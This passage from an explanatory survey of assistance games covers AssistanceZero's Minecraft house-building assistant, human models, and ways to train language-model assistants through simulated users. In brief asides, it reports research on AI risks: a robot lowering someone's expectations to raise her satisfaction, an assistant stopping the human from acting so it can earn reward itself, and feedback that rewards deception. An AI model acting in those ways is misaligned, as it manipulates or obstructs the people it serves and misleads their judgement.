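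The satisfaction term has the same weakness as real-time reward. Tsoi and colleagues note that people judge results against their expectations, so a robot can please someone by exceeding low ones. It could therefore also raise her satisfaction by lowering her expectations first. They call the general problem influential inseparability, meaning that a robot that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate her. They argue that designers can limit only the influence that the model represents, for example by capping how fast the robot may change her trust.

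These safeguards are still proposals. In a preliminary study, students were told to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who did not know the instruction could usually tell which (rank correlation 0.69). This shows that a robot's movements affect how competent people think it is. The study did not test whether a robot can shape people's expectations or values over months, or whether a cap on its influence would work.

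## An assistant for building houses in Minecraft

Most of the assistance games described so far are small enough for a program to list every goal the human might have. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) also used such a list, and updated the probability of each goal separately. The possible goals were four coloured gems in one test and 6 to 12 household tasks in another.

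In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with about 10^400 possible goals. By their count, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20, though Fern and colleagues' folder test had 226. No program can apply Bayes' rule to 10^400 goals one by one, so a neural network has to estimate the assistant's belief about the goal.

### Blocks and blueprints

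Minecraft is a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, a human and an assistant build a house together. She sees a transparent blueprint of it and the assistant does not. They can watch each other but cannot talk. The parts of the game are:

- The state is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air), together with the players' positions and inventories.
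- A player can move in six directions, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Placing requires a location and a block type, which brings the number of possible actions to over 20,000, though few are valid at any moment.
- The reward parameter θ is the target house, which specifies a block type for every location.
- The reward is R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), where d is the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current blocks into the target. A correct action by either player earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The formula in the paper has the two terms the wrong way round.)

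The rewards add up to the total progress on the house, but later progress counts for less. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a correct block 20 steps from now is worth 0.36 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.006. The assistant therefore has little reason to give up progress now for information it would only use much later in a game, which can last 1,500 steps.

The target houses come from a dataset in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled some of the houses down to fit the grid and kept separate sets for training and testing. Most arrangements of blocks are not houses, and an assistant can use the regularities of the houses people build to guess what comes next. It can dig out a foundation with very little guessing once it has seen the outline, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

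### Learning to do nothing

Once the human's policy is fixed, she becomes part of the dynamics and the assistant faces a POMDP, as in the hidden-goal model. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't.

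The main problem is probably noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant is right 60% of the time when it breaks a block to dig a foundation. Each attempt earns either 1 or −1, so the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and it takes about 100 attempts to tell that average from zero with reasonable confidence. The human's own successes and mistakes count towards the same reward and add more noise. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements and breaks are wrong, so the clearest pattern in its experience is that building loses points, and it stops building.

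Laidlaw and colleagues tested 21 combinations of changes to the algorithm. The assistant's contribution ranged from −14.4% to 7.2% of the house, where a negative value means that it undid some of the human's work or left blocks in the wrong places. The best version rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

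### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Tree search needs to know what state and reward each move leads to. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden θ, and so does the next state, because it depends on what the human does. AssistanceZero therefore predicts both:

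1. A neural network with a memory reads the history h of states and actions. It estimates how good each assistant action is, how much reward will follow, which block type belongs at each location, and what the human will do next.
2. The search picks an assistant action, favouring those that have scored well in earlier simulations and promising ones it has rarely tried. It draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the next state.
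3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses:
   R̂ = Σ p(θ | h′) R(s, aH, aR; θ), with the sum over θ. Here h′ is the history with the two new actions added.
4. It continues from h′ until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before. There it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward, and updates the scores of all the actions that led there.
5. After 100 simulations, the assistant chooses an action, with a higher probability for those the search picked more often.

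After a batch of play, the program trains the network to predict the true house, the human's actions and the rewards that followed, and to choose actions as the search did. The assistant then plays again with the improved network.

This gives the network much better information than PPO did. The blueprint of the true house provides the right block type for all 1,100 locations at every step, whereas the reward is a single noisy number. The assistant never sees the blueprint while it plays, but the training program can use it afterwards.

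The history h′ includes the human's simulated action, so the search, unlike hindsight optimisation, can account for what the assistant would learn from her. The assistant's own actions, however, are not evidence about the house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that an assistant that ignores this may treat the fact that it has not moved as evidence that the human wants something she can do without help.

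Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the human and assistant completed more of the house, and the human did about a fifth less work. The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search during the test and followed the network's first choice, so the search is useful mainly for training. In a smaller test, the assistant's contribution fell from 25.2% to −0.6% when the network had no memory.

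### Which human to practise with

The assistant can only learn to help a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 games. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Two of the models learned to maximise reward without these data, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three models learned to imitate the recorded players, one from the games with a helper, one from the games without, and one from both. The last three combined imitation with planning using piKL, a tree search for high reward that starts from the actions that are likely under the imitation model.

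The table compares four of the models with real people. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on games that people played alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
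| Imitation plus planning, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a game and it built too slowly. Adding planning to imitation brought the building speed close to people's. This match is partly by design, because Laidlaw and colleagues considered human speed when they tuned the balance between planning and imitation.

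They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst, which is consistent with the earlier results from Overcooked. Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model that was based on all 18 games for their remaining experiments.

The comparison also tests the formalism's assumption that the human follows a Markov policy πH(aH | s, θ), which depends only on the current blocks and the blueprint. But an imitation model with memory predicted people better than one without, with errors of 1.89 and 2.13 respectively. Including what the person had just done in the model's input also improved its predictions.

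This does not prove that each person's behaviour depends on the past. A model with memory can also use earlier actions to infer whether it is imitating a skilled player or a beginner, and adjust its predictions. Either way, a model given only the state and the goal lacks useful information. Adding each player's skill to the state might restore the Markov property if skill is all that is missing.

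The policy πH(aH | s, θ) also leaves out the assistant's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this by citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that the human has an optimal policy of this form. But in that result, her policy also depends on the robot's belief, which is how she knows what to teach it. The piKL human plans as though the assistant will do nothing. The assistant therefore learns to help someone who largely builds as if alone, apart from any habits the model has copied from people who had a helper. By Milli and Dragan's ranking, this is the safer mistake, but it loses the benefits of deliberate teaching.

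### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on how companies train language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprints removed. It acted mainly when it was confident about what the human would do next, much like code autocomplete. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the experienced helper in the recorded games. This step corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate good answers.

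The piKL human model needed 245 placements and breaks when building alone, 240 and 241 with these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuned assistant learned to help from only nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million steps. But being able to train without more human data is also one of AssistanceZero's main advantages.

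Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times. The first attempt was for practice, and the other four were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human who could not see the blueprint. The order varied between participants, and nobody knew which assistant they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
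|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by imitation | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer placements and breaks with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. One broken block is strong evidence about its neighbours if walls usually have an even height, and the network had learned enough about houses to use that evidence.

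The study is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated human can help real people, even though the simulation was based on only five people. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because a program can score each block of a house against a blueprint, and a misplaced block is easy to see and remove.

### Learning what she wants while helping

The usual alternative to an assistance game is reward learning, in which one module estimates the human's reward function and another then optimises it. On the podcast TalkRL, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah explained an argument against this separation that he and his colleagues had made in 2020. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns what the human wants and acts on it, so its plans can include learning more later.

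Shah's example is a robot that must bake a pie for Alice while she is at work. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three need the same crust. The best plan is to make the crust, ask her about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A robot with separate modules cannot form this plan, because the module that chooses its actions cannot ask questions or take a later answer into account.

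Suppose Alice will be home in an hour, the crust takes an hour and the rest of the pie takes another. The right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour. If the robot guesses the filling now, the pie is worth 0.9² / 3 = 0.27 on average. If it waits for her answer before starting, the right pie is ready after three hours and is worth 0.73. If it makes the crust first and then asks, the pie is worth 0.81.

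Shah describes two further advantages of an assistant. First, it can ask only the questions that matter for its plans. A household robot designed only to learn Alice's reward function might ask where she would hide if aliens landed, because the answer is part of that function. An assistant would wait to ask until a landing seemed likely. Second, an assistant can learn from Alice's actions and help her during the same task. If she starts to collect the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

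The two approaches are equivalent if all communication comes before all action. According to Shah, alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting does not give the full benefit of assistance, because the modules still plan separately. The best assistance policy is hard to compute, but AssistanceZero shows that a learned approximation can be good enough for a large game.

RLHF separates the two steps during training, but Shah distinguishes how a system learns from how it behaves afterwards. A language model trained on human feedback could still learn to ask questions and adjust its plans. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that standard RLHF discourages this because it rewards single responses, and a clarifying question may look worse than a confident answer. People giving feedback can also reward deception if they see only part of what happened. In an assistance game, the score depends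 on the true goal, not on anyone's opinion of the result.

However, the designer then needs a true goal for every training game and a reliable way to score it. In Minecraft, the blueprint provides both. The AssistanceZero results also do not establish that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF assistant. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and the researchers were unsure how anyone would judge whether a step left was better than a step up.

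### From blocks to language models

Assistance games have not become a standard way to train language models. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan looks back on the assistive bandit and concludes that such models were too hard to apply directly to large systems. By 2022, the default was RLHF, which doesn't include a human acting alongside the AI or explicitly model a person's uncertainty about what she wants.

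Laidlaw and colleagues leave applying this method to language models for future work, but they describe how it could be done. Messages would be the actions, the conversation so far would be the state, and the hidden θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, another would learn to help, and a third would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, which would give the assistant an incentive to fix bugs the user had not noticed.

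Parts of this plan now exist. The set-up in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is close to the one-player version of an assistance game. The simulated user has a goal taken from a real conversation, and the assistant sees only the messages. The simulated user serves as the transition model, and a judge with access to the goal scores the assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask questions by withholding parts of a complete task description and limiting how much the assistant may interact. The paper then evaluates the assistant with real users, measuring the quality of the result and the burden on the user.

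Some assistants are trained on a reward other than the hidden goal. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants learned to maximise the average rating over the turns of a conversation. All the trained versions satisfied more items on a checklist of task requirements than the original model did, and those trained with the paper's own simulators did best. But a reward based on ratings of each turn resembles the real-time reward that led the system to influence Bob, and it does not necessarily favour a question that helps only later.

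As in Minecraft, the results depend on the human model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* warns that an assistant trained with a language model playing the user may learn to help that simulator instead of people. A model trained to be a helpful assistant is also an odd choice to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents a model trained specifically to act as a user, and finds that it behaves more like real users than GPT-4o does when instructed to play one.

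Chat logs alone are not enough to learn from, because they record what people wrote but usually not why. In assistance game terms, they contain the human's actions without θ. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore adds conversations in which users explained why they wrote each message and how they reacted to the replies. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each player a blueprint.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the ideas of assistance games without any training. It replaces the fixed θ with a changing set of goals in ordinary language. For example, someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and then rule out dairy products. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies.

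Their program prompts existing language models to propose possible sets of goals, compare them in pairs and drop those that seldom win. In shopping, household and programming tasks with simulated users, at least one version did as well as or better than assistants that had no list of goals. Language models also did most of the scoring.

A separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that the program has more trouble generating the right goal than picking it from a list. When the right answer was among the candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the program had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, no better than the other methods.

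Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant without inferring the user's reward. The assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to hand back control at important decisions. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them. The training uses only existing text, so it needs no simulated user or judge.
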